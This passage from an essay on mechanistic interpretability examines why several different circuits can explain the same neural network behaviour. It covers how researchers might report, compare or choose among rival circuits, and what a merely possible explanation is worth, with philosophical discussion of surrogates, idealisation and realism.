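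Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network, with two layers of 128 neurons, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 in the final layers alone. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. But they had given the final hidden layers only three neurons each, so they were again counting the circuits of a tiny network, and the result shows less about larger networks than it seems to.

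In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for IOI in GPT-2, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289, out of roughly 32,500, and they shared only 96. Each produced the right name every time with everything else set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the network normally supports the task through many different mechanisms, which they distinguish from a backup that starts to work only after damage.

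The evidence does not establish that much. A search that adjusts thousands of on-off switches until the remaining network performs a task is a kind of training, and it may assemble a circuit that the intact network never uses as a unit. Another measurement makes this worry more serious. Removing the first circuit and leaving everything else running reduced accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. But the whole second circuit was still running, apart from the 96 shared connections. If it had been doing the task independently, accuracy should have stayed high. Either the shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

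*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) comes closer to an exhaustive check in language models. In pretrained models from three families, it tests every subset of the group of neurons that a researcher would report as the explanation of an answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The number of explanations that pass the tests may therefore vary from prompt to prompt within the same model.

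### How circuits change with the data and the settings

Circuits for one task can also differ because researchers used different examples or different settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on IOI sentences. The effect of a connection typically varied from one sentence to another by about half its average size. With EAP, a fast approximation that many researchers use instead, the variation was often larger than the average.

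They then drew 100 new datasets from the original one by sampling with replacement, and used each to search for a circuit. They measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Across three tasks and three models, the average overlap was 0.56. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, it was 0.80.

Settings mattered even more in some cases. For the year task in a version of Llama 3.2, two sets of options produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections. The circuits gave a different answer from the model on 19% and 20% of prompts, respectively, so they were about equally good, but they shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Because the circuits differed in size, the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger had contained the smaller.

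Some of this instability comes from failed searches rather than from having too many good explanations. On IOI, all seven circuits for the same Llama model disagreed with it on at least 69% of prompts. None was a serious candidate, so the differences between them mostly show that the search failed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard also point out that their measure treats every connection as equally important and could miss a stable core.

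How much circuits overlap also depends on the components they are built from. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models, building some from whole attention heads and MLPs and others from single neurons. The circuits of heads and MLPs shared most of their components even when the tasks were unrelated. The neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks but varied much more within a task.

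### When two circuits are really in competition

When two circuits for the same behaviour pass the same tests, they may be different descriptions of one mechanism or redundant mechanisms that both operate. They may also make incompatible claims, of which at most one is true.

Makou and colleagues give good evidence for rival descriptions in a copying task. A model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They searched five Pythia models for circuits, using common and rare tokens separately, and found 75. The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. A core shared by most token groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Internal states from runs on rare and common tokens were also interchangeable.

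The most likely explanation is that each search represented the same mechanism slightly differently. Makou and colleagues checked that they could have detected a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, they first confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model. The same procedure then found circuits that differed in function as well as in appearance. They did not look for differences between features inside a component, so their conclusion applies only to whole components and the connections between them.

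Redundant mechanisms can contribute to the same output at the same time. On the ordinary Dallas prompt, the two-step route to "Austin" and the direct shortcut may both do so, in which case a circuit for either one correctly describes part of what happens. But a backup that does nothing until something else fails plays no part in the original behaviour.

Suppose that circuits A and B can each produce "Mary" alone, and that the intact network scores "Mary" 10 points above "John". Both circuits might contribute, with A supplying 6 points and B 4, or A might supply all 10 while B is only a backup. Removing A might leave the lead at 10 in either case, because B makes up the loss. But if a researcher removes A and holds B at its original activity, the lead falls to 4 if both were contributing and to 0 if B was a backup.

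Claims are incompatible when they give conflicting accounts of what the same parts do. For example, the digit adder's hidden neurons could encode the answer only as an amount or only as an angle, but not both. Similarly, the "Texas" features could affect the answer only by identifying the state or only by directly promoting the word "Austin", but not both.

Only incompatible claims prevent a circuit from moving from how-possibly to how-actually. If circuits A and B cannot both be right, then whatever the evidence $E$,

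$$P(A \mid E) + P(B \mid E) \leq 1$$

If two incompatible circuits start out equally probable and predict every result equally well, neither can become more than 50% probable, however many tests they both pass. With ten such circuits, the limit is 10%. No such limit applies to two descriptions of one mechanism, or to two mechanisms that operate together, because both claims can be true and the same evidence can make both highly probable. Even when the limit applies, researchers can accept what the competing circuits have in common. For example, the "Texas" features influence the answer in both the state-first and word-push circuits.

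Whether two claims about circuits compete often depends on whether they refer to "a circuit" or "the circuit." Saying that "*the* circuit that produces the answer runs through Texas" rules out a second route, while saying "a circuit" allows one. Many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted would stop competing if they were presented only as descriptions of one place where the network runs the algorithm.

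Other disputes become testable once someone states them precisely. Whether the neuron that adds two inputs works as an OR gate or an AND gate depends on which differences in its activation the later neurons respond to, since the neuron itself is not purely either one. A researcher can test this by changing the activation from 2 to 1. The output should stay the same if the network uses the neuron as an OR gate, because both values count as "true", but it may change if the network uses the neuron as an AND gate.

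### Reporting every circuit that survives

One remedy is to stop presenting a single circuit as the winner. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (February 2026) recommend that researchers state what quantity they want to know, which interventions they allow, and which hypotheses they cannot tell apart with their evidence. They call these hypotheses an equivalence class. In their example, only one of two iron filings is magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them does not show which one, but bringing a magnet near them does.

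Researchers would also say what evidence would make the class smaller. To show that a circuit was necessary on a particular prompt, they would have to demonstrate that the output would have been different without it, and specify what they hold fixed. To show that it was the only one, they would have to rule out the other pathways within a defined set. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. A report of the Dallas experiment in this style would list word-push as a rival explanation not yet ruled out, and the largest-city question as a test that could rule it out. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard similarly want every published circuit to come with a measure of how much it changes when someone resamples the data.

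The main objection is that nobody can list every circuit that passes the tests in a large network. GPT-2's 32,500 connections have more than $10^{9{,}700}$ possible subsets. In practice, researchers will report the passing circuits that they have thought of or that their search tends to find, and readers may mistake that list for a complete one. An incomplete list is still better than reporting a single circuit, provided that the report says how the researchers searched.

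Joshi and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic view, which they attribute to Neel Nanda and others, that researchers should judge a method by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. On that view, it may not matter how many explanations pass the same tests. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is a guide to other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first and fail on the others. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to rely on a circuit in new conditions. It matters less to someone who can test again whenever conditions change, but that person is no longer asking how the network actually produces the behaviour.

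### Choosing by explanatory virtues

When the evidence is equal, scientists often prefer the explanation that is simpler or that accounts for more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, want interpretability researchers to do this systematically. They describe a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and gave apparently valid explanations of the same model that contradict each other. To choose in such cases, they collect properties of explanations that they regard as signs of truth. The ones they consider most important are simplicity, success in predicting new data, and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change makes it worse, which they express as a local maximum of

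$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation $E$ gives to the data, and $k(E)$ is a measure of its complexity. A circuit whose labels can be changed after each failed prediction, with no loss elsewhere, would do badly by this standard.

Choosing the simpler explanation can mean choosing a false one. In the Boolean experiment, anyone who counted parts would prefer the table with four entries to the five neurons that the network actually uses. Counting parts is also only one way to measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss two others, the length of the description and the length of the shortest program that could generate it, and note that different measures can rank explanations differently. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, simplicity could not single out one explanation.

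Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour a more rigorous method called the compact proof, in which researchers use an explanation to prove that the model's accuracy is at least a certain amount. An explanation that captures the mechanism should allow a proven minimum close to the true accuracy, with much less calculation than checking every input. The method rewards explanations that are both accurate and simple, and it leaves less room for personal taste. But in 2025 Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote that nobody knew how to prove informative minimums this way for much larger models.

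Of the listed virtues, success in predicting new data is the most useful for deciding between incompatible circuits, because it requires researchers to look for a case where the circuits' predictions differ. Simplicity is more useful for deciding which circuit to test first.

### Testing methods on known mechanisms

Researchers can also learn how far to trust a method by trying it on networks whose mechanism they know, such as those that Tracr compiles or that Gupta and colleagues trained to contain a chosen circuit. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, did this with a method for deciding whether two models use the same algorithm. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort and two that count, for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built each algorithm into a transformer,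 then generated 100 variants of each transformer with different designs and weights but the same algorithm.

Their method compares the internal representations of two models and of altered versions of them. If the models share an algorithm, an altered version of one should resemble the other model about as often as it resembles its own original. The resulting measure was high for models with the same algorithm and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting models. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, so the method separates broad families of algorithms more sharply than similar algorithms within a family.

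The method compares two models, so it does not directly distinguish between two explanations of one model. But a researcher could build a separate network to follow each explanation and see which one resembles the original. For the digit adder, one network would add magnitudes and the other would add by rotation.

Chen and colleagues object that such benchmarks assume a single right answer. A method loses marks for finding any circuit other than the built-in one, even if the network also contains and uses that circuit. The objection is fair if the builders have checked only that their mechanism is present, but weaker if they have also checked that nothing outside the mechanism affects the output, which was the purpose of Gupta and colleagues' extra penalty.

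A more serious problem is that networks with known mechanisms seem to be easier to explain. The hand-written circuits passed all three of the 2024 tests, but none of the discovered circuits passed all three. Geng and colleagues found that, with donor signals, the faithfulness score misranked 8.7% of pairs of automatically discovered circuits in networks with known mechanisms and 18.0% in pretrained language models. Testing a method on a known mechanism can reveal faults for researchers to study, but a method that succeeds there may still fail on a language model, where nobody has the answer to check it against.

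## What a circuit that remains merely possible is worth

Many candidate circuits will stay untested, or will get the same test results as rival circuits. Some philosophers think such an explanation can be valuable even if it never turns out to be true. Others hold that an account of a network fails at its purpose unless it describes the mechanism the network actually uses.

### When knowing less seems to help

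Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, points out a problem with the popular view that how-possibly explanations are valuable because nothing we know rules them out. The less people know, the fewer explanations they can rule out, so on this view ignorance would create value.

His example comes from early 2021, when some people developed unusual blood clots after AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. A haematologist said the cause might be the vaccine's vector (the modified virus that carries it), an additive, or something in the production process. Later research pointed to the vector. Someone without medical training could have ruled out fewer causes and so would have had a longer list of possible explanations, but hardly anyone would call that list more valuable.

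The problem is worse when an explanation comes from a process that nobody fully understands, such as a simulation or a neural network. A simulation may reproduce a phenomenon only because of a computational quirk that its users may be unable to detect. Attribution graphs have the same problem, since a reader who doesn't know that transcoders can skip steps will consider more graphs possible than a reader who does.

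Verreault-Julien offers three answers and illustrates each with a case in which scientists use a neural network to explain something else. In circuit research, scientists try to explain the network itself, which changes how well the answers work.

### Knowing what algorithm the process runs

John Fennell and colleagues wanted to know which colours are hardest to see in a forest and in a semi-desert. A computer screen can show 16,777,216 colours, far too many to test on people. They timed people searching for randomly coloured targets, and also processed the images to imitate red-green colour blindness, which most mammals have. They then trained a network to predict the times for all the other colours. The results suggest that tigers are orange because orange looks green to their prey, and a green coat would hide a tiger little better.

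Verreault-Julien draws on the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who distinguishes knowing what algorithm a system runs from knowing how its code carries it out or what happened on a particular run. He thinks Fennell's team had some knowledge of the algorithm. The problem was simple, since only the target's colour varied within each setting. The team also tested the predictions for 25 of the colours on people, and the results supported them.

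That check supports the tiger explanation, which needs only the right detection times. But the check is on outputs alone, and a network could produce the same outputs in many ways. A circuit explanation is meant to show how the network arrived at its answer, so researchers cannot justify their graph by appealing to knowledge of the algorithm, which they drew the graph to discover. They do know the algorithm of the local replacement model, but that model is a different network from the one they want to explain.

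A closer parallel to the 25 colours is a check on the method that produces the graphs, such as Ameisen and colleagues' comparison with real interventions. Good results there are a reason to trust an untested graph from the same method more than a guess. But they are ordinary evidence that the graph is right, so they do not show that bare possibility is worth anything.

### Saying which kind of possibility is meant

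Some neuroscientists treat image-recognition networks as candidate explanations of how the brain sees, because the networks predict brain recordings fairly well. Nobody understands in detail how these networks build their representations, but Verreault-Julien argues that we still know something about them mathematically. If a function can describe what the brain does, the universal approximation theorems imply that some network can approximate that function. He calls this a first step towards a causal explanation.

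This does dissolve the paradox, because the value now comes from a proof instead of a gap in our knowledge. But the value may be small, since the theorems support rival accounts of the brain equally well. Similarly, one network could answer the Dallas prompt by finding the state first and another could answer it from memory, and neither possibility favours the Texas route.

A claim that a circuit is possible is worth more if someone doubted it, as in the rhyme case, or if the claim is more specific. For example, showing that Claude 3.5 Haiku's architecture could run a circuit would be a reason to prefer that circuit to any alternative that needs more layers than the model has. The Dallas graph alone does not show this, because it uses cross-layer features that Claude 3.5 Haiku does not contain.

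### Being worth pursuing

DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It does this very well, and although its users cannot say how it reaches a particular prediction, researchers have built explanations on its output. Early in the pandemic, one team noticed that the drug haloperidol seemed to reduce production of the COVID-19 virus while dextromethorphan increased it, although both act on the same receptors in the cell. Another team used AlphaFold's model of Nsp6, a viral protein that interacts with those receptors, to simulate how it binds with each drug. The binding differed, which may explain the opposite effects. A third team used the predicted shape of a different viral protein to guide its electron microscopy and obtained that protein's complete structure.

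Verreault-Julien concludes that such explanations deserve further work even before anyone can say whether they are true. He admits that the connection between deserving work and being true is "elusive".

This answer suits attribution graphs best. The Dallas graph gave Lindsey and colleagues the idea for their suppression and swap experiments. A transcoder with random weights would also yield a graph that ends in "Austin", but nobody could label its features, so nobody could use the graph to plan experiments of this kind. We can therefore tell the two graphs apart by asking what is worth pursuing, but not by applying the bare formula "possibly ($p$ because $q$)".

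For circuits, the connection with truth is also less elusive than he fears. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 places in a network controls an answer and that testing a place takes an hour. Testing them in random order takes about 500 hours on average. If a graph picks out 20 places to test first, and there is a 50% chance that the right place is among them, the average falls to about 260 hours. At 20% it is about 410 hours. At 2% the graph saves no time, because 20 places picked at random would do as well. A graph used in this way can therefore save a good deal of work even if it is probably wrong, but only if it points to the right place more often than chance would.

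### Surrogates that everyone knows to be inaccurate

A bolder defence is that a simplified model can be valuable even when people know it is wrong. The usual example is LIME, a method for explaining a single decision by an opaque model. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula might show that a supposed wolf detector was responding to snow in the background. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that explanations like this "must be wrong", because the original model doesn't use such a formula.

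Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses a reply by the philosopher Will Fleisher, who compares LIME with the idealisations of natural science. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects how pressure, volume and temperature are related, and ignoring it makes the relation easier to see. Fleisher argues that LIME is a legitimate idealisation of the same sort. It simplifies, marks which parts of the input made a difference to the decision, and directs attention to one causal pattern among the many inside the model. On his view, people can understand a network through a false formula, just as physicists can understand gases through a false law.

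In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez defends inaccurate surrogates on different grounds. These surrogates are very simple imitations of a whole model, such as short lists of rules or small decision trees. In one case, researchers extracted a decision tree from a complicated model that rates patients' risk of type 2 diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the model, but patients can see from it that lowering both their cholesterol and their tobacco use may change their rating.

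Páez denies that such surrogates are idealisations in either of two standard senses. Some idealisations are temporary, and scientists remove them when they have better mathematics or faster computers. Removing all the simplifications from a surrogate would only give back the opaque model. Other idealisations keep only the factors that really make a difference, but many surrogates can be equally accurate, and they may rely on different factors. The value of a surrogate must therefore lie in what people can do with it. They understand the model to the extent that they can use it and correctly predict what would happen if the inputs changed, and researchers can test this by asking them questions.

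This is a good defence of the diabetes tree, because a patient needs to know how inputs relate to outputs. It does not extend to circuits, which are claims about the steps in between. In a footnote, Páez calls surrogates "clearly inadequate" for developers who want to intervene on the algorithm, which is what researchers do when they suppress "Texas".

### Telling an idealisation from a deception

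In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. It therefore overstated the pollution from farms and understated the pollution from highways, and the modellers later removed the limit. The ideal gas law is also false, but physicists still use it. Sullivan objects that Fleisher describes what LIME aims to do without checking whether it succeeds, and proposes a test for telling falsehoods like the 5-kilometre limit from those like the ideal gas law.

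Researchers begin by stating the purpose of the explanation. They then say what type of idealisation they are using and why it suits that purpose, and turn its standards into a rule that they can check. Finally, they find out whether the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. For idealisations that should distort only what makes no difference, Sullivan considers two main rules. Let $b$ be the original model and $e$ the surrogate. One rule requires the same output for every input:

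$$b(x) = e(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

The other concerns what the surrogate leaves out. If $X$ is the full set of input features and $I_e$ contains those that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, then removing any of them from the original model's input should leave its decision unchanged:

$$b(X - Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subset I_e$$

Methods like LIME do not satisfy the matching rule. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the removal rule, but other researchers had built models for which LIME's explanations hid the most important feature. These methods therefore probably distort some things that do make a difference.

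The Dallas graph automatically passes the matching rule on its own prompt, because the error terms make the local replacement model's output match that of Claude 3.5 Haiku. An equivalent of the removal rule would be much harder to pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku itself would still have to output "Austin" when researchers disabled any combination of the parts that the graph omits. The graph could pass only if they held the attention patterns fixed, since the network cannot answer without them and the graph does not explain them.

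Whether that allowance is fair depends on the purpose. Someone asking how "Texas" affects "Austin" once attention is in the right places can ignore how it got there, much as a physicist can ignore collisions in a thin gas. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the main thing to explain is where attention goes, so freezing it is more like the 5-kilometre limit. Similarly, the extra feature in Olah's toy case does little harm to someone who only wants accurate outputs, but it would mislead someone asking whether the network had memorised that data point.

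The final stage matters for circuits too, since the Dallas diagram can mislead readers who do not know that it describes a replacement model.

### The demand for real mechanisms

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard. They define the field as the search for explanations with four properties. The explanation must be about the network itself, not a larger product that contains it. It must also be ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist; causal-mechanistic, meaning that it traces a chain of causes without gaps; and falsifiable. One of their examples, "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk", describes a chain of causes but is not ontic, because there is no aether. Another, "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten", refers to something real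 but describes no steps, so it is not causal-mechanistic.

The definition rests on an argument that a circuit is either a correct or an incorrect account of the process by which a trained network produces its outputs. How the network will handle inputs it has never seen depends on that process. An account that fits the known outputs but gets the process wrong may give people only the illusion of understanding. It also wastes access to the network's internals, because people could have studied the outputs without it.

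It is harder to say how researchers would know they had found the real process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the well-known argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They think we have reason to believe an explanation is roughly right if it accurately predicts the activations at every layer and those activations represent things the network uses.

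The Boolean experiment is a counterexample, because the transcoder's lookup table perfectly reproduced the activations of a two-step network. Training explains the match, since it adjusted the transcoder to reproduce those activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formally define faithfulness as a close match between the explanation's activations and the network's at each layer, and the table meets that definition. Elsewhere they also require the causal structure to match at each stage, and the table fails that requirement. The causal requirement is the one that reflects their view, and checking it requires interventions.

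### Accepting a circuit without believing it

Colombo, Hartmann and van Iersel, in *Models, Mechanisms, and Coherence*, agree that scientists should explain things by describing mechanisms, but deny that scientists must believe the descriptions. Many successful theories have been replaced by ones nobody had imagined, and today's may be too. They therefore adopt Weiskopf's evidential reading of "how-actually", and add that a how-actually model must be the best supported one available, with support above some threshold.

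If truth does not decide which model to accept, Colombo and colleagues think coherence should play a large part. The parts of a model should fit with one another, with accepted results and with other models. Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse included "activation particles" that matched nothing real in the nerve. Colombo and colleagues still consider the particles legitimate, because the model fitted what biologists knew about membranes, ions and electrical currents. A model in which ions pass through a membrane made of Swiss cheese would fit none of this. They also judge the parts of a model by their usefulness, for example in suggesting further experiments.

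A realist can object that scientists who manipulate a part and get the predicted effect have shown that the part exists. Colombo and colleagues reply that every manipulation relies on some theory of how the equipment works, and that scientists often judge a manipulation's success by how well the result fits what they already accept. Since coherent beliefs are not in general more likely to be true, a successful manipulation does not oblige anyone to be a realist. This reply has some force for circuits, because describing an added vector as "inserting California" already assumes a theory of features, though seeing that the model's answer changed to "Sacramento" requires hardly any theory.

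Coherence is an especially risky guide to circuits. The Dallas diagram fits the way a person would answer the question, which makes it attractive whether or not it is true. It also fits the graphs from Gemma-2-2B, but those come from transcoders too, so they are not fully independent evidence. Antirealists often worry about things that are too small or distant to observe, but that worry is weaker here because anyone with a network's weights can read off every activation. Their worry about explanations that nobody has thought of still applies in full.

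An untested circuit remains merely possible even under antirealism, because Colombo and colleagues still require strong evidence before they call a model how-actually. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would ask for many of the same experiments, but the two groups would disagree about what to believe if those experiments succeeded.

### What each use requires

A circuit needs the least support when it is used to suggest an experiment. It only has to do better than chance, because the researcher loses only some time if it is wrong. A merely possible circuit can also refute a claim that something cannot happen, which Páez notes is a recognised use of toy models in economics. For example, a circuit that shows how a language model could plan a rhyme refutes the claim that no language model can, though it does not show that any particular model does.

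Steering a behaviour within tested conditions takes more evidence, but the evidence can be about the intervention instead of the circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves allow that monitoring or steering a model may need a less exact explanation than a guarantee about its safety. If someone only wants the Dallas prompt to produce "Sacramento", inserting the "California" features works whether they identify the state or simply promote the word. Suppose that an intervention of this kind succeeds on 300 prompts drawn at random from those it will meet in use. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

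$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

so the failure rate is probably below 1%. This reasoning makes no mention of how the network works. The circuit helped someone find the intervention, and the tests now justify using it. They justify it only for prompts of the same kind, and only as regards the side effects that someone measured.

Prediction in untested conditions is different, because rival circuits with the same record can disagree about what comes next. State-first and word-push, for instance, disagree about the largest-city question. With the invented probabilities used earlier for the answer "Los Angeles" (0.8 and 0.05), a researcher who gives the state-first circuit a probability of 0.27 should expect that answer with a probability of

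$$0.27 \times 0.8 + 0.73 \times 0.05 \approx 0.25$$

If other tests had raised the circuit's probability to 0.9, the figure would be about 0.73. Past success gives no reason to rely on one of two equally successful circuits over the other, even if, as an antirealist may say, we should rely on a well-confirmed model without believing it. A test for which the two circuits predict different results can give such a reason, but a merely possible circuit is by definition one that has not yet beaten its rival on such a test.

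The circuit does not need to be right in every detail. The prediction of "Los Angeles" depends on the network finding the state first, so it stands even if the graph includes the wrong units. Someone who plans to delete those units also needs them to be the right ones. A circuit that is right about the prompts researchers tested may still be wrong about new ones, because the network may process them differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku may plan some couplets and improvise others, so a correct account of how it wrote one may not predict how it will write the next.
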